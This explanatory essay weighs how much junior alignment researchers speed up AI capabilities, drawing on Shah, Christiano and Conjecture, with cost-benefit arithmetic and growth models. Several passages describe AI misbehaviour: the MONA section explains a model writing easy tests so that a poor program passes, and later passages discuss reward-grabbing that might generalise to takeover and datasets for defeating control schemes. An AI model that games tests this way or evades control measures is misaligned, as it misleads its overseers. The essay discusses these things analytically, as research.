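# Rohin Shah's view that junior alignment researchers need not worry much about speeding up AI capabilities

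## What does Rohin Shah say about capabilities externalities, and to whom?

AI capabilities are the things AI systems can do, such as reasoning, writing code or planning. Alignment research, or technical safety research, is work on making those systems do what their developers or users intend. A technique that makes a model more obedient or more honest may also make it more capable. When safety work advances capabilities as a side effect, researchers call that progress a capabilities externality.

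A training method from Google DeepMind shows how safety research could also improve capabilities. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant to prevent cheating that takes more than one step. For example, a model that has to write a program might first write tests that are easy to pass, then write a poor program that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior preceded a reward, so it would strengthen the writing of weak tests as well as the poor program. Under MONA, an overseer scores each step separately by judging how much good it is likely to do later, so setting up the cheat earns no reward. Rohin Shah, whose team worked on the method, told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that MONA might also improve capabilities, since feedback on each step teaches a model more than a single score at the end. That was a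 guess, and Shah said the team's paper did not really go into the question.

People who fear misaligned AI care about such side effects because they could shorten timelines, the time left until AI systems reach a given level, usually one that could be catastrophic if they are misaligned. A graph in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, marks the arrival of the first lethal AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) as a hard deadline for solving alignment. Conjecture argued that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI should regard faster public progress toward it as obviously bad. But avoiding a project also means losing the safety progress it would have brought, so a researcher choosing what to work on has to weigh one loss against the other.

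Shah has defended the argument that the first loss is usually small. He did his PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where, according to his forum biography, he worked on systems that learn to assist a person whose goals aren't specified at the start. He also wrote summaries of new research for the *Alignment Newsletter*, and he now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Readers have some reason for caution because his employer builds some of the most capable models in the world, though he says he speaks only for himself.

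### The FAQ and the 2023 thread

Shah's *FAQ* (January 2021) gives career advice to would-be alignment researchers. Its description of alignment jobs reached more readers through *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a 2022 guide that copies it almost in full. The description distinguishes research leads, who add value mainly by choosing good projects, from research contributors, who add value mainly by carrying projects out quickly. It covers the skills each job needs and whether a PhD helps, but not capabilities externalities. Shah's comments under Conjecture's post are a better record of his view on those.

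Conjecture had set out to rebut two arguments. The first was that advancing capabilities does little harm if others would soon have done the same. The second was that drawing out existing models' abilities early avoids an overhang, in which unused capability builds up and might be released suddenly later. The company took its examples mainly from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has put numbers on the question, and praised both him and Shah for stating such positions publicly.

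Some copies of the thread omit the commenters' names, but Conjecture attributes a question in the longest critical comment to Shah, and the writer of that comment says he has worked only at CHAI and DeepMind. The follow-ups that continue his side of the exchange are very probably Shah's too.

In his main comment, Shah wrote that if others would soon do the same work, the negative effect of doing it is small, but that this is not a reason to cause that effect. Nobody could reasonably use the argument to defend pure capabilities work. It implies at most that a minor side effect need not rule out a safety project that is worth doing for other reasons. He gave no figure of his own for how much a typical safety researcher speeds up AI, and he spent more effort on Conjecture's claim that small pushes compound, which he rejected.

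In one of the follow-ups, Shah agreed that having less time for alignment research is bad, all else equal, and added that to his knowledge nobody in the debate thought advancing capabilities was uniformly good. But he objected to a rule against doing anything with a negative effect, whatever its benefits. He called that principle "extremely weird" and asked the commenter he was answering, who worked at OpenAI, why anyone who held it would have joined that company. The commenter withdrew the strong version and defended a milder one, that closing overhangs usually does more harm than good, so proposals to do it deserve extra scrutiny. Shah replied that people should argue for such a claim directly instead of asserting it and then raising the burden of proof.

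Conjecture had also claimed that far more effort goes into arguments for advancing capabilities than into arguments for caution. Shah thought this was "pretty false" of the arguments that safety researchers hear. As arguments for caution, he cited the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* and a whole forum tag about restraining AI development. For advancing capabilities, he could cite only a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and a short post by one other person. He later remembered two more arguments that appeal to alignment researchers, but they did not change his judgment. One was that geopolitics may get worse, so it would be better for AGI to come sooner, and the other was that AGI could help with the world's other problems. His tally was informal and dates from early 2023, and his claim was only about what safety researchers hear. He readily agreed that in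 the wider world more effort goes into arguments for advancing capabilities.

Conjecture replied that alignment researchers are part of the wider world, that many work at companies building advanced AI, and that they are as sensitive to status as anyone else. Shah partly agreed, and would not have objected if the post had warned researchers that they might be biased because people around them admire capabilities work. But he doubted that outside arguments influence them much, since they believe in a serious risk of catastrophe because of their own community's arguments, even though most of the world tells them that this belief is foolish.

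The two sides also disagreed about what safety researchers feel pulled toward. Conjecture listed venture capital, publications, prestige and the excitement around new models. The commenter from OpenAI agreed, and added wishful thinking: it is pleasant to believe that the danger is small. Shah expected many alignment researchers not to recognize themselves in this. He proposed other motives:

- discomfort at possibly contributing to a problem that could end humanity
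- social pressure among effective altruists and rationalists, two communities with a strong interest in AI risk, to work on safety rather than capabilities
- a taste for philosophical or mathematical puzzles over engineering
- the wish to do something big and meaningful, which could draw a person to either kind of work

Shah wrote that the social pressure and the wish for meaning affected him most, and that the discomfort had affected him in the past. This is self-report, and his experience came from an academic safety center and a company's alignment team. Someone on a product team may well feel the incentives that Conjecture described. The disagreement matters for advice because, if Shah is right about his peers, they already tend to avoid anything that looks like capabilities work, and another warning is likely to make them drop projects they should have kept.

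Conjecture explained in the thread that its main target was people who deliberately push the frontier and justify it as a help to alignment. It also worries about accidental side effects and has an internal policy on sharing risky information. But Shah's point about size concerns only accidental acceleration, so it is little help to someone deciding whether to join a team whose job is to make models stronger.

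### Why the argument fits juniors best

Shah's comments in the thread do not distinguish junior researchers from senior ones. Other people have argued that juniors in particular need not worry much, starting from the work that beginners do. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* advises them to learn basic deep learning and then reimplement a few foundational papers in their intended area. Reproducing a published result adds nothing new to the field. The guide roughly estimates that a student with a decent chance at a top-20 PhD program has one first-author workshop paper and is about third author on a conference paper. Work at that level can be good, but it seldom changes what the leading companies can build.

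The guide also says that a student's early projects need not help alignment. The important thing is to have a supervisor who has time, publishes regularly and cares about the topic, because good mentorship is scarce. Shah gave feedback on the guide, but he may not endorse every line.

Shah's FAQ distinguishes between leads and contributors. This distinction also suggests that junior researchers need not worry much about speeding up AI capabilities, although the FAQ's job descriptions do not draw that conclusion. A new contributor mostly carries out projects that somebody else proposed, so it is mainly up to the person who chose a project to consider whether it would speed up AI.

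One forum writer has argued that restraint also harms juniors. The writer had seen a prospective PhD student in machine learning worry about having to do capabilities research, and someone advise the student to at least make sure the research was unimportant. The writer thought this was bad advice because a person who spends years avoiding deep thought about AI will develop badly, at the stage of a career when learning is most valuable and the chance of moving timelines is lowest. The writer also thought that personally following such advice would not have delayed AGI at all. It would have led to a much worse understanding of AI and a greater fear that AGI was imminent, because the writer's early ideas for improving AI would have kept looking brilliant.

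That is one person's reflection, and it doesn't account for the skills a student gains by working without restraint. Those skills last for a whole career, and some students will later use them to build stronger models. The argument is strongest for people who are fairly sure they will stay in safety. It is weaker for a junior employee of a frontier company, whose code may go straight into a leading model, than for a student reimplementing old papers at a university.

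80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* collects views from at least eleven experts on whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities. One of them thought that the effective altruism community "seems to generally overfocus on the badness of speeding capabilities". This remark is about the whole community, so it supports Shah's advice to juniors only indirectly, but it shows that he was not alone in thinking the worry had grown out of proportion.

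### The beliefs behind the view

Shah discussed careers again in his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which the interviewer, Wiblin, says was recorded on December 4, 2025. He said his team increasingly needed people who would do the obvious thing and get it into a product, which meant more software engineering and less pursuit of the ideal research paper. He recommended that outsiders who want companies to use their work talk to somebody at a company first. They should then offer a solution or a way of measuring a problem, try the simplest method before a fancy one, and check how much computing power a solution needs and how much delay it adds. He did not advise anyone to check whether a project might speed up AI. He gave as a reason to join a company safety team that such teams are probably the biggest force in making AI systems safe on a technical level.

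Several of Shah's beliefs about AI make this lack of concern easier to understand, although he did not connect them to capabilities externalities. He considers catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify a career spent preventing it, but he does not expect it by default. A common argument for expecting it is that developers will accidentally train models to deceive them. Shah agrees that this could easily happen, but he thinks training will use tasks that last perhaps a week or a month, so models would most naturally learn to grab reward within that period. A plan to take over the world requires much longer-term goals. He knows of no argument that rules out short-term cheating generalizing into long-term ambition, but he does not think we should expect it.

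He placed little weight on the good behavior of current models, because the problems that first worried him arise when AI becomes too capable for people to follow its reasoning. His optimism also predates his job. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, held in August 2019 when he was still a PhD student, he gave an extremely rough estimate of a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those concerned about the long-term future did nothing more. The lower someone's estimate of the risk, the less harm they would expect from losing a month of preparation.

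Shah also expects AI progress to be fairly continuous relative to inputs such as computing power and labor. Progress could still become very fast in calendar time if AI systems take over AI research and add enormously to the labor available. Continuity lets a safety team learn about the next model from the last one. He described his team as preparing for problems between three months and five years ahead, with slowing down or pausing development among the options if it finds itself unprepared. If progress is continuous in this way, a model that arrives slightly earlier would reduce preparation time somewhat, but would be unlikely to take the world past a danger point that nobody foresaw.

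He has long been skeptical of deliberate efforts to slow AI down. He has written that, even setting feasibility aside, they could build up overhangs and would probably most affect the developers who care most about safety. When an 80,000 Hours listener asked why he didn't work on slowing AI instead, he said that by far the biggest obstacle to a global pause is that people do not agree that AI is going to take over the world. He thinks good scientific evidence, in either direction, would do the most to settle that disagreement, so he wants researchers to establish whether each next step of scaling is safe. At the time, he thought the next step was safe. If a later one is not, he said, having produced evidence of that will be immensely helpful to those who want a pause. Some of the projects that junior researchers give up to avoid speeding up AI might have helped settle the disagreement.

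## How much can one safety researcher speed up AI?

The numbers in this debate come mainly from Paul Christiano, who based them on rough guesses and told people to check the facts of each case.

Christiano first expected that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He guessed that adding 10% more people to capabilities work would speed up progress by only about 3%, because new researchers crowd into problems that others are already working on and do not bring more computing power. Safety researchers should have a smaller effect because they are not trying to speed anything up. These figures imply that safety researchers' total effect stays under 1% as long as the average safety researcher adds less than a third as much to capabilities as someone who works on them directly.

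### Christiano's cost-benefit model

Even a small speed-up could be a bad bargain if safety work achieved little in return. In a comment under Conjecture's post, Christiano compared the harm with the benefit, using three quantities:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He guessed 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety research.
- B is how much a safety researcher who ignores side effects speeds up capabilities, relative to working on them directly. He guessed 10%.
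- C is the harm of getting capabilities a month sooner, relative to the good of getting a month's more safety research done. He guessed 10.

If every safety researcher works for a month, together they produce a month of safety progress and also advance capabilities by A × B of a month. If A and B are both 10%, that is 1% of a month, or about seven hours. Faster capabilities do C times as much harm as faster safety research does good, so the harm as a share of the benefit is A × B × C. That share is 10% if A is 10%, and 1% if A is 1%.

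C is above 1 because everyone preparing for advanced AI loses the month, including people outside safety research. Christiano's figure of 10 assumes that safety research makes up about a tenth of all useful preparation. He thought C had been much lower when little preparation was happening outside safety research, and would rise as the world responded to AI. By that reasoning, C is probably higher now than when he wrote in early 2023. At C = 30 the harm would be 3–30% of the benefit, and at C = 100 it would be 10–100%.

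He considered B the most important disagreement, however. His impression was that other people in the safety community put it at around 100%, and at more like ten times that for "good alignment work". The answer changes a great deal with B, as this table shows for C = 10:

| B | Harm as a share of benefit, if A = 1% | Harm as a share of benefit, if A = 10% | Christiano's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
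| 0.1 | 1% | 10% | Not a major consideration |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | Worth thinking about |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% | A major consideration in choosing projects |

Harm equals benefit when B = 1/(A × C), which is 1 with a broad definition of safety research and 10 with a narrow one.

A value of 10 means a safety researcher advances capabilities ten times as much by accident as by trying. That sounds absurd, but some people believe safety researchers have unusually good ideas because they think harder than others about what advanced AI will look like. Christiano agreed that they have more interesting ideas than making models bigger, but he thought most of those ideas were irrelevant to progress, since the field has consistently gained more from spending on bigger models than from cleverness.

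Another forum commenter gave reasons to expect a low B. Researchers are attached to their own directions, so they are hard to win over to a new one, even on purpose. People in the field usually know what is holding them back and lack only a solution, so pointing out the obstacle helps little. And it is generally harder to make progress by accident than by trying. Someone replied that a single idea now spreads very fast, and that a list of unsolved problems could have a big impact if it contained one that was real and underappreciated. Both could be right, because B could be low on average but very high for a few projects.

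### Corrections, and the cost of being careful

Christiano thought most corrections to the model were reasons to worry less. The model counts safety research as only a tenth of everything that makes AI safer, but it treats capabilities research as the only thing that shortens timelines. He thought capabilities research was under 30% of what shortens them, with the rest including growth in computing power, experience with products and the training of more skilled people. With this correction, he put the harm at more like 1% of the benefit. The correction overlaps with his earlier guess that 10% more researchers would bring only 3% more progress, because both reflect the importance of computing power, so they shouldn't both be applied in full.

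There are also arguments for worrying more. Some people argue that alignment research has to happen in sequence, so extra researchers cannot make up for lost time. Christiano disagreed and saw little evidence for this. A more basic objection is that much safety research does not make anything safer, and if the benefit is close to zero, even a tiny harm outweighs it. Christiano replied that such work would be a waste even without side effects, so critics should argue about whether it helps.

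His other main argument is about the safety progress lost by avoiding a project. If the whole field avoided 30% of possible safety topics, Christiano guessed that it would lose at least two to four times 30% of its output, because everyone would crowd into the remaining topics, where each extra person adds less. The upper figure can't be literally true, since four times 30% is more than the field's entire output. But even a 30% loss would be far more than the 1–10% that the field could save by causing no side effects at all.

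The same reasoning applies to a choice between two projects. Christiano compared one that yields 1 unit of safety and no capabilities with another that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, where a unit is whatever takes a given amount of labor to discover. He preferred the second, and proposed scoring projects as safety progress minus X times the acceleration, where X is an exchange rate. The second project scores higher whenever X is below 9, and his other guesses imply that X is only between 0.1 and 1. It equals A × C, because a unit of labor is a larger share of the small safety field than of the large AI field. This is why he objected to rules such as Dan Hendrycks's, under which safety researchers should minimize their effect on general capabilities.

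Christiano still wanted AI development to be slower, and thought that, all else equal, researchers should choose topics that speed up capabilities as little as possible. He was much more concerned about people deliberately advancing AI to make it safer, which he called "a way bigger deal" than accidental side effects.

### One researcher's share

These figures describe the whole field, but we can use them to estimate roughly how much one person matters. Suppose 1,000 safety researchers together speed up AI by 1%, the top of Christiano's range. Each year, they would bring advanced AI closer by 1% of a year, or about 88 hours, which is an average of a little over five minutes per researcher.

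Everyone who is preparing for AI loses those five minutes. At C = 10, that does as much harm as losing about 53 minutes of the whole field's safety research. An average researcher contributes a thousandth of the field's yearly progress, or nearly nine hours of it, so the harm is again 10% of the benefit. This matches the model, which gives 1% when A and B are both 10%, and 10% after multiplying by C.

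A company's decisions can have a much larger effect. Anthropic announced at the end of November 2026 that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Six weeks is about 12,100 times as long as five minutes. One company's delay does not hold up the whole field for that long, but even a small fraction of six weeks would exceed the speedup an average safety researcher could cause in a lifetime.

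Contributions are likely to be very unequal, which the average doesn't show. If one of the thousand researchers caused half of the total effect, that person would bring AI closer by about 44 hours a year and each of the others by less than three minutes. A student reimplementing old papers is almost certainly among the others, but an engineer at a frontier company might not be. The calculation also assumes that speeding up AI by an hour now brings later progress forward by only an hour. People who believe that progress compounds dispute this.

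### How the guesses hold up in 2026

Christiano's guess that capabilities research is under 30% of what shortens timelines now looks too low. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published internal company data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心, he argued that algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of the same computing power, accounts for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

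But algorithmic progress depends on computing power and data as well as researchers' effort. Kaplan also said that computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. They studied only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Their budgets were only about 10^19 operations, so the split may be different in the largest models.

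The effects of research and computing power are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A student's discovery may therefore have little effect until a company with a lot of computing power uses it, and the student may not be able to tell beforehand how much it will matter.

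If Christiano's 30% correction were dropped entirely, the harm would go back to 1–10% of the benefit. A more recent model of research gives a similar answer for his first estimate. It comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to study how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

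In this model, 10% more labor with the same computing power gives about 5.4% more progress, well above Christiano's 3%. If the extra 10% are safety researchers who add a tenth as much to capabilities as people working on them directly (B = 10%), they amount to 1% more labor and give about 0.55% more progress. That is under 1% even on the extreme assumption that all AI progress comes from software. The total passes 1% only if B is above about 18%, so Christiano's first estimate is fairly safe unless B is much higher than 10%.

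Kaplan's data also suggests that B is higher for some kinds of safety work. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but 机器之心 gives their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index as 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The difference came from later training, mainly reinforcement learning. A lot of alignment work changes that stage of training, including MONA and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Researchers who improve methods at that stage are working close to the source of recent capability gains, unlike most who study how to detect deception in a finished model.

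AI systems now do a lot of the research themselves, so the number of human researchers is a poorer guide to how fast research moves. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast in early 2026. The independent evaluator METR later studied the acceleration at Anthropic with unusual access. According to Tadepalli, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli thinks the share falls below 50% after allowing for the company's growing supply of computing power. The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

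AI help doesn't by itself change Christiano's ratio. If a safety researcher gets twice as much done with AI agents, both the benefit and the side effects double. The ratio changes if AI helps one kind of research more than the other, which some safety researchers want to bring about.

### Making models better at alignment research

They want to improve the skills that alignment research needs and models lack, such as philosophical reasoning and careful thinking about questions whose answers can't be checked. AI systems could then do more of the safety work before the most dangerous models arrive. In 2026 a writer on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, argued that this is a bad bet.

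The writer first argued that capabilities research needs the same skills. Models that reason better about messy questions may also become better at choosing research directions or inventing new ways to train models. The writer gave the example of "let's think step by step", a phrase that people added to prompts to get more careful answers. This seemingly small trick worked on many kinds of problem and helped lead to today's reasoning models. Even if a technique improved only philosophy at first, companies might use it for something else.

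The second reason was that AI's lack of skill may not be the main obstacle. People have to trust AI before they hand alignment research over to it, and current models can be sycophantic or dishonest. Some other safety efforts, such as campaigning for a pause or building technology to verify how AI companies use their chips, need time. Better AI would do little for these efforts but would help the companies a lot.

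The writer also saw a contradiction in the usual defense. People who favor this work tend to think it is tractable and neglected by companies, but when someone raises side effects, they answer that companies have already found all the easy improvements. It is hard to see how both can be true if the skills overlap. The writer was not confident that the work does more harm than good, and mainly objected to taking an unnecessary risk when other projects look equally promising.

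A researcher who works on training data for this purpose replied that the side effects are real and shorter timelines are bad, but complained that the post hardly weighed these harms against the benefits. Most alignment projects have some side effect, so pointing one out does not show that another project is better. The same researcher had argued more generally, in *A simple argument about capabilities externalities versus opportunity costs*, that companies already put enormous effort into general capabilities such as AI research, so an outsider adds little to them, but if the outsider gives up a good safety project, nobody else may do that work.

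To answer the charge of contradiction, the researcher imagined being one of the last speakers of Ainu, an indigenous language of Japan, and wanting models to debate ethics in it. One person could probably make models much better at that, because nobody else is trying. Debating ethics in Ainu takes much the same skill as debating it in English, but the same person could do very little to improve models' English. Improving models' philosophy could work the same way. The researcher added that a new training technique is likely to spread to other uses, though a company would probably have found it anyway. Data such as recordings of philosophers' discussions, or a test of philosophical reasoning, is less likely to help with anything else.

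The critic and the researcher again disagree about B. The critic fears that it is high because reasoning skills transfer, while the researcher thinks it is low because they transfer poorly and companies are already working on the rest. Both relied mostly on examples. The critic cited cases where training on logic problems improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests. The researcher had heard from people who work on capabilities that training on one type of task usually doesn't carry over very far, with several exceptions. One could test this directly by training a model on philosophical data and measuring whether it gets better at AI research. The critic promised to reconsider if someone showed a clear case of a narrow skill improving without a method that others could apply more widely.

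The researcher pointed out that if one person can have a large effect on a skill that companies neglect, as the Ainu argument holds, the same is true of dangerous skills. The researcher worried much more about abilities that would help an AI take over but are far from anything companies are trying to train. One such ability is finding flaws in control schemes, the monitoring and restrictions that developers use to contain a model they don't trust. A junior researcher who builds a dataset of ways to defeat such schemes cannot assume that a company would soon have taught its models the same thing.

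## Do small contributions add up or compound?

In its 2023 post, Conjecture gave several reasons to distrust small estimates such as five minutes a year per researcher. The main one was compounding. Progress often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and flattens when a line of research runs out of gains. Conjecture drew one such curve and a second with a small early increase, and the second reached the level of the first lethal AGI much sooner. It also warned that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration, the total would grow quickly.

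Conjecture also doubted that others would soon have made the same advances, because few people work at the frontier of machine learning and an idea that seems obvious to one of them may not occur to the rest. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which users prompt a model with phrases such as "let's think step by step". By Conjecture's account, the idea stayed for a few years within a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on a language model. When it became public, companies began training models to reason this way.

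Conjecture wanted much stronger evidence than usual before anyone advanced capabilities for the sake of alignment. Capabilities work brings money and prestige, so people will find plausible arguments for it faster than they find the flaws in those arguments. Any group can also go ahead without asking the others. If ten groups each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a harmful project is worthwhile, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them goes ahead.

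This demand for evidence mostly concerns Conjecture's main target, people who push the frontier on purpose because they think nearly dangerous systems are more useful for safety research. A student whose analysis tool happens to help somebody debug a model isn't relying on that theory, but if small contributions compound, the student still has reason to worry about speeding up capabilities.

### Raising an exponential curve

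Shah answered the compounding argument with a short piece of mathematics. Suppose capabilities, C, grow in proportion to their current level:

dC/dt = kC

If capabilities C grow exponentially at rate k, raising C by a fraction x moves the field ahead by ln(1 + x)/k, and this lead in time stays constant. For example, if capabilities double every year, a 1% jump puts the field about five days ahead, and it is still about five days ahead when AI reaches the dangerous level. Shah therefore saw nothing to gain from thinking about compounding. To find how much a contribution shortens timelines, one can estimate how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress.

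The gap in capabilities does grow, because 1% of a large number is more than 1% of a small one. Conjecture's reply relied on this in an example about money. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment and that sum grows by 20% a year, it will be worth $12.4 billion after ten years. But if the field started with $100 billion, that would have grown to $619 billion, so the extra money is still 2% of what the field would have had without it. Investment reaches any given level about 40 days early, both at the start and ten years later. Shah asked why Conjecture was now measuring in dollars, which were not on its graph, and why the discovery should have the same value whenever someone makes it. If the discovery instead adds 2% whenever it is made, it would add $12.4 billion if it came ten years later.

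He also objected that the graph's "small" increase brought catastrophe forward by a third to a half of the time left, so one contribution would have to equal everything the rest of the field would achieve in that time. Shah thought this would take something like a training method that matched GPT-3 with the computing power of GPT-2, its much weaker predecessor. Another commenter similarly argued that if a jump brings AGI in 10 years instead of 15, it must have contained five years of progress.

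Conjecture answered that the graph was only an illustration, and that people can't easily see at the time how large the effects of their actions will be. It did not think more equations were worthwhile, because nobody has a detailed enough model of progress. The warning that people may misjudge the size of a contribution is reasonable, but it differs from the original claim that a contribution which really is small will take away a lot of time later. The commenter from OpenAI, who was more sympathetic to the post, agreed with Shah that the post's exponential model was no evidence for the original claim.

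Shah's formula also weakens the argument from chain-of-thought prompting. A discovery speeds up the field by the time it would need to make an equal amount of progress of any kind, which can be much less than the time it would need to find the same trick. Even if nobody else would have found a 1% improvement for three years, it puts a field that doubles every year only five days ahead. If others would have found it before the deadline, the gain may be gone by then, since the field cannot benefit from the same discovery twice.

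### When growth itself changes

Shah made his argument about exponential growth, but it holds for any model in which growth depends only on the current level. If dC/dt = f(C), where f is any positive function, a jump from C₁ to C₂ saves

∫ dC/f(C), taken from C₁ to C₂

This is exactly the time the field would have taken to get from C₁ to C₂. A simple S-curve and hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, both fit this description. Compounding doesn't shorten the timeline under a hyperbolic model, although the commenter from OpenAI had suggested it might, but the date of a contribution does matter there. If dC/dt = kC², capabilities would become infinite on a particular date. A 1% jump five years before that date brings it forward by 18 days, while a 1% jump six months before brings it forward by less than two. The early jump saves more time because the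 field is growing more slowly then and would have taken longer to make the same gain.

This kind of growth is a realistic possibility. According to 80,000 Hours, Christiano argued in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that capabilities will probably improve much faster in 2027 and 2028, as AI automates AI research.

The result does not hold if a contribution raises the growth rate itself. A permanent 1% increase in the rate shortens the remaining time by about 36 days if ten years are left, and by about 72 days if twenty are left. An early push therefore shortens the remaining time more than a late one, as Conjecture feared. This could happen with a research tool that speeds up all later work, or with a product that draws in investment, as ChatGPT did.

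Conjecture made this argument about chain-of-thought prompting, which it thought had made models more impressive and useful and so attracted attention and money. But Christiano thought the technique caught on when models became good enough to use it, that people at AI companies had discussed it many times, and that any delay in its spread had almost no effect on timelines. He added that whatever effect there was must have come almost entirely from delaying the growth of investment. Both sides thought investment was an important way for such techniques to affect timelines, but they disagreed about how much this one had increased it.

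It also matters how long the faster growth lasts. If the same investors would have arrived a year later anyway, growth is 1% faster for only that year, and advanced AI arrives less than four days sooner. The 1% figure is the top of Christiano's range for all safety researchers together. If one average researcher's work in a single year raised the growth rate by 0.001%, and the increase lasted ten years instead of one, advanced AI would arrive about 53 minutes sooner instead of five. A junior researcher's contribution would have to be very unusual for this effect to change the decision about a project.

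Conjecture also argued that AI research could have taken a different path if GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not drawn attention to scaling up large general models. Researchers might instead have combined smaller, specialized systems, which Conjecture considered safer. A formula for a single level of capability cannot capture this effect, because someone who sets a field's direction can do harm or good that has little to do with how many days they speed it up. Few researchers ever have that much influence, and a beginner is very unlikely to have it.

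### Overhangs

The formula can also overstate the effect of a contribution, because companies need time to build data centers, raise money and train staff even if a new method arrives early. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from using more computing power and half from better software. If better software did not speed up the growth of computing power at all, a month's worth of software progress would bring later capabilities forward by only half a month.

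Christiano thought something similar was true of AI progress in general. In his example, making AI look a year more advanced now shortens timelines by only half a year, because investment, chips, skills and products speed up by less than a year. The world loses a year at today's level of AI but regains half a year at a later stage. He also thought later time was more valuable, since safety research becomes more useful and the world takes more precautions as the danger approaches. If a later year is worth twice as much as a present one, the half-year regained fully offsets the year lost.

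Shah thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, though the later slowdown made it less harmful than it looked. He also said progress could be significantly harmful if catastrophically risky AI was very close. His 2026 forecast makes that exception more relevant, because a slowdown that would take years to arrive helps little if AI research is about to speed up.

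The same reasoning explains the fear of overhangs, since holding back one cause of progress does not stop the others. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities, during which chips keep improving. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train models with much more computing power than before. Capabilities might then grow extremely fast, leaving safety researchers less time to study the newest models and society less time to get used to them.

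Shah has been skeptical about slowing AI down, partly because he thought overhangs in computing power and the efficiency of algorithms would make it easier for a future misaligned AI to take over. The longer these overhangs build up, the less it takes to make a dangerous system.

Conjecture replied that closing an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities faster. Nobody knows which capabilities are safe in which models, so it considered each advance a gamble with worse odds than the last. Shah did not see how this answered Christiano, who had only said that closing an overhang was one good effect of discovering capabilities.

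The commenter from OpenAI had a better objection. If an overhang is all that separates the world from AGI, closing it sooner is obviously bad. Closing an overhang early is clearly good only if somebody is almost certain to close it eventually and closing it early doesn't affect later capabilities. The second condition fails if impressive demonstrations attract more investment, or if people gain new insights from having the better models for longer. The commenter imagined a button that completes half of all the remaining research at once and then stops progress until the world has caught up. Pressing it would give people years to study the better models without bringing AGI any closer, whereas real advances may bring it closer.

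The evidence for a later slowdown is thin. AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies that depend heavily on one input, as vehicles depend on engines, and found none. In the thread under Conjecture's post, someone from the organization also described unpublished work comparing two simple models of progress. In one, the underlying trend depends only on the date, so an unusually large advance today doesn't change what people should expect later. In the other, advances of random size arrive at random times, and a large one means every later level is reached sooner.

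The description of the results is confusing, but the commenter concluded that a large advance did not seem to change the percentage rate of later progress. This suggests a technology that gets ahead stays ahead, contrary to Christiano's view. The commenter still guessed that Christiano was right, and called the work "super preliminary", with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics.

The overhang argument is also easy to abuse. Ngo (2026), in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, accuses Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, of using overhangs in computing power to justify faster progress until it became more useful to push for making more chips, which would add to the overhang he had warned about. A commenter objected that Ngo's original wording misrepresented Christiano, and Ngo changed it. The commenter argued that reducing overhangs makes a safety project's side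 effects less bad than they first appear, but that the project still needs some other benefit to be worth doing.

The question matters little in practice for a junior researcher. If declining a project delays AI by only a few minutes, the overhang it creates is equally small.

### If every safety researcher did the same

Small accelerations do add up, as Conjecture said, but so do the safety benefits when 1,000 researchers do the same kind of work. If each researcher produces a benefit b and a harm h, together they produce 1,000b and 1,000h, so the ratio of harm to benefit is still h/b. At about five minutes each, they bring AI closer by about 88 hours a year, and in return the world gets a full year of the field's safety research.

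The ratio of harm to benefit can change if one grows faster than the other. If doubling the number of researchers doubled the harm but increased safety progress by only 50%, harm that was 10% of the benefit would rise to about 13%. Christiano also expected diminishing returns on the capabilities side, which would tend to lower the ratio.

Doubts about the benefit matter much more. Suppose the harm from speeding up capabilities is estimated at 10% of the benefit, assuming that every safety project achieves something. If only one project in ten does, the harm is actually 100% of the benefit, although most of those projects would be a waste of time even if they did not speed up capabilities.

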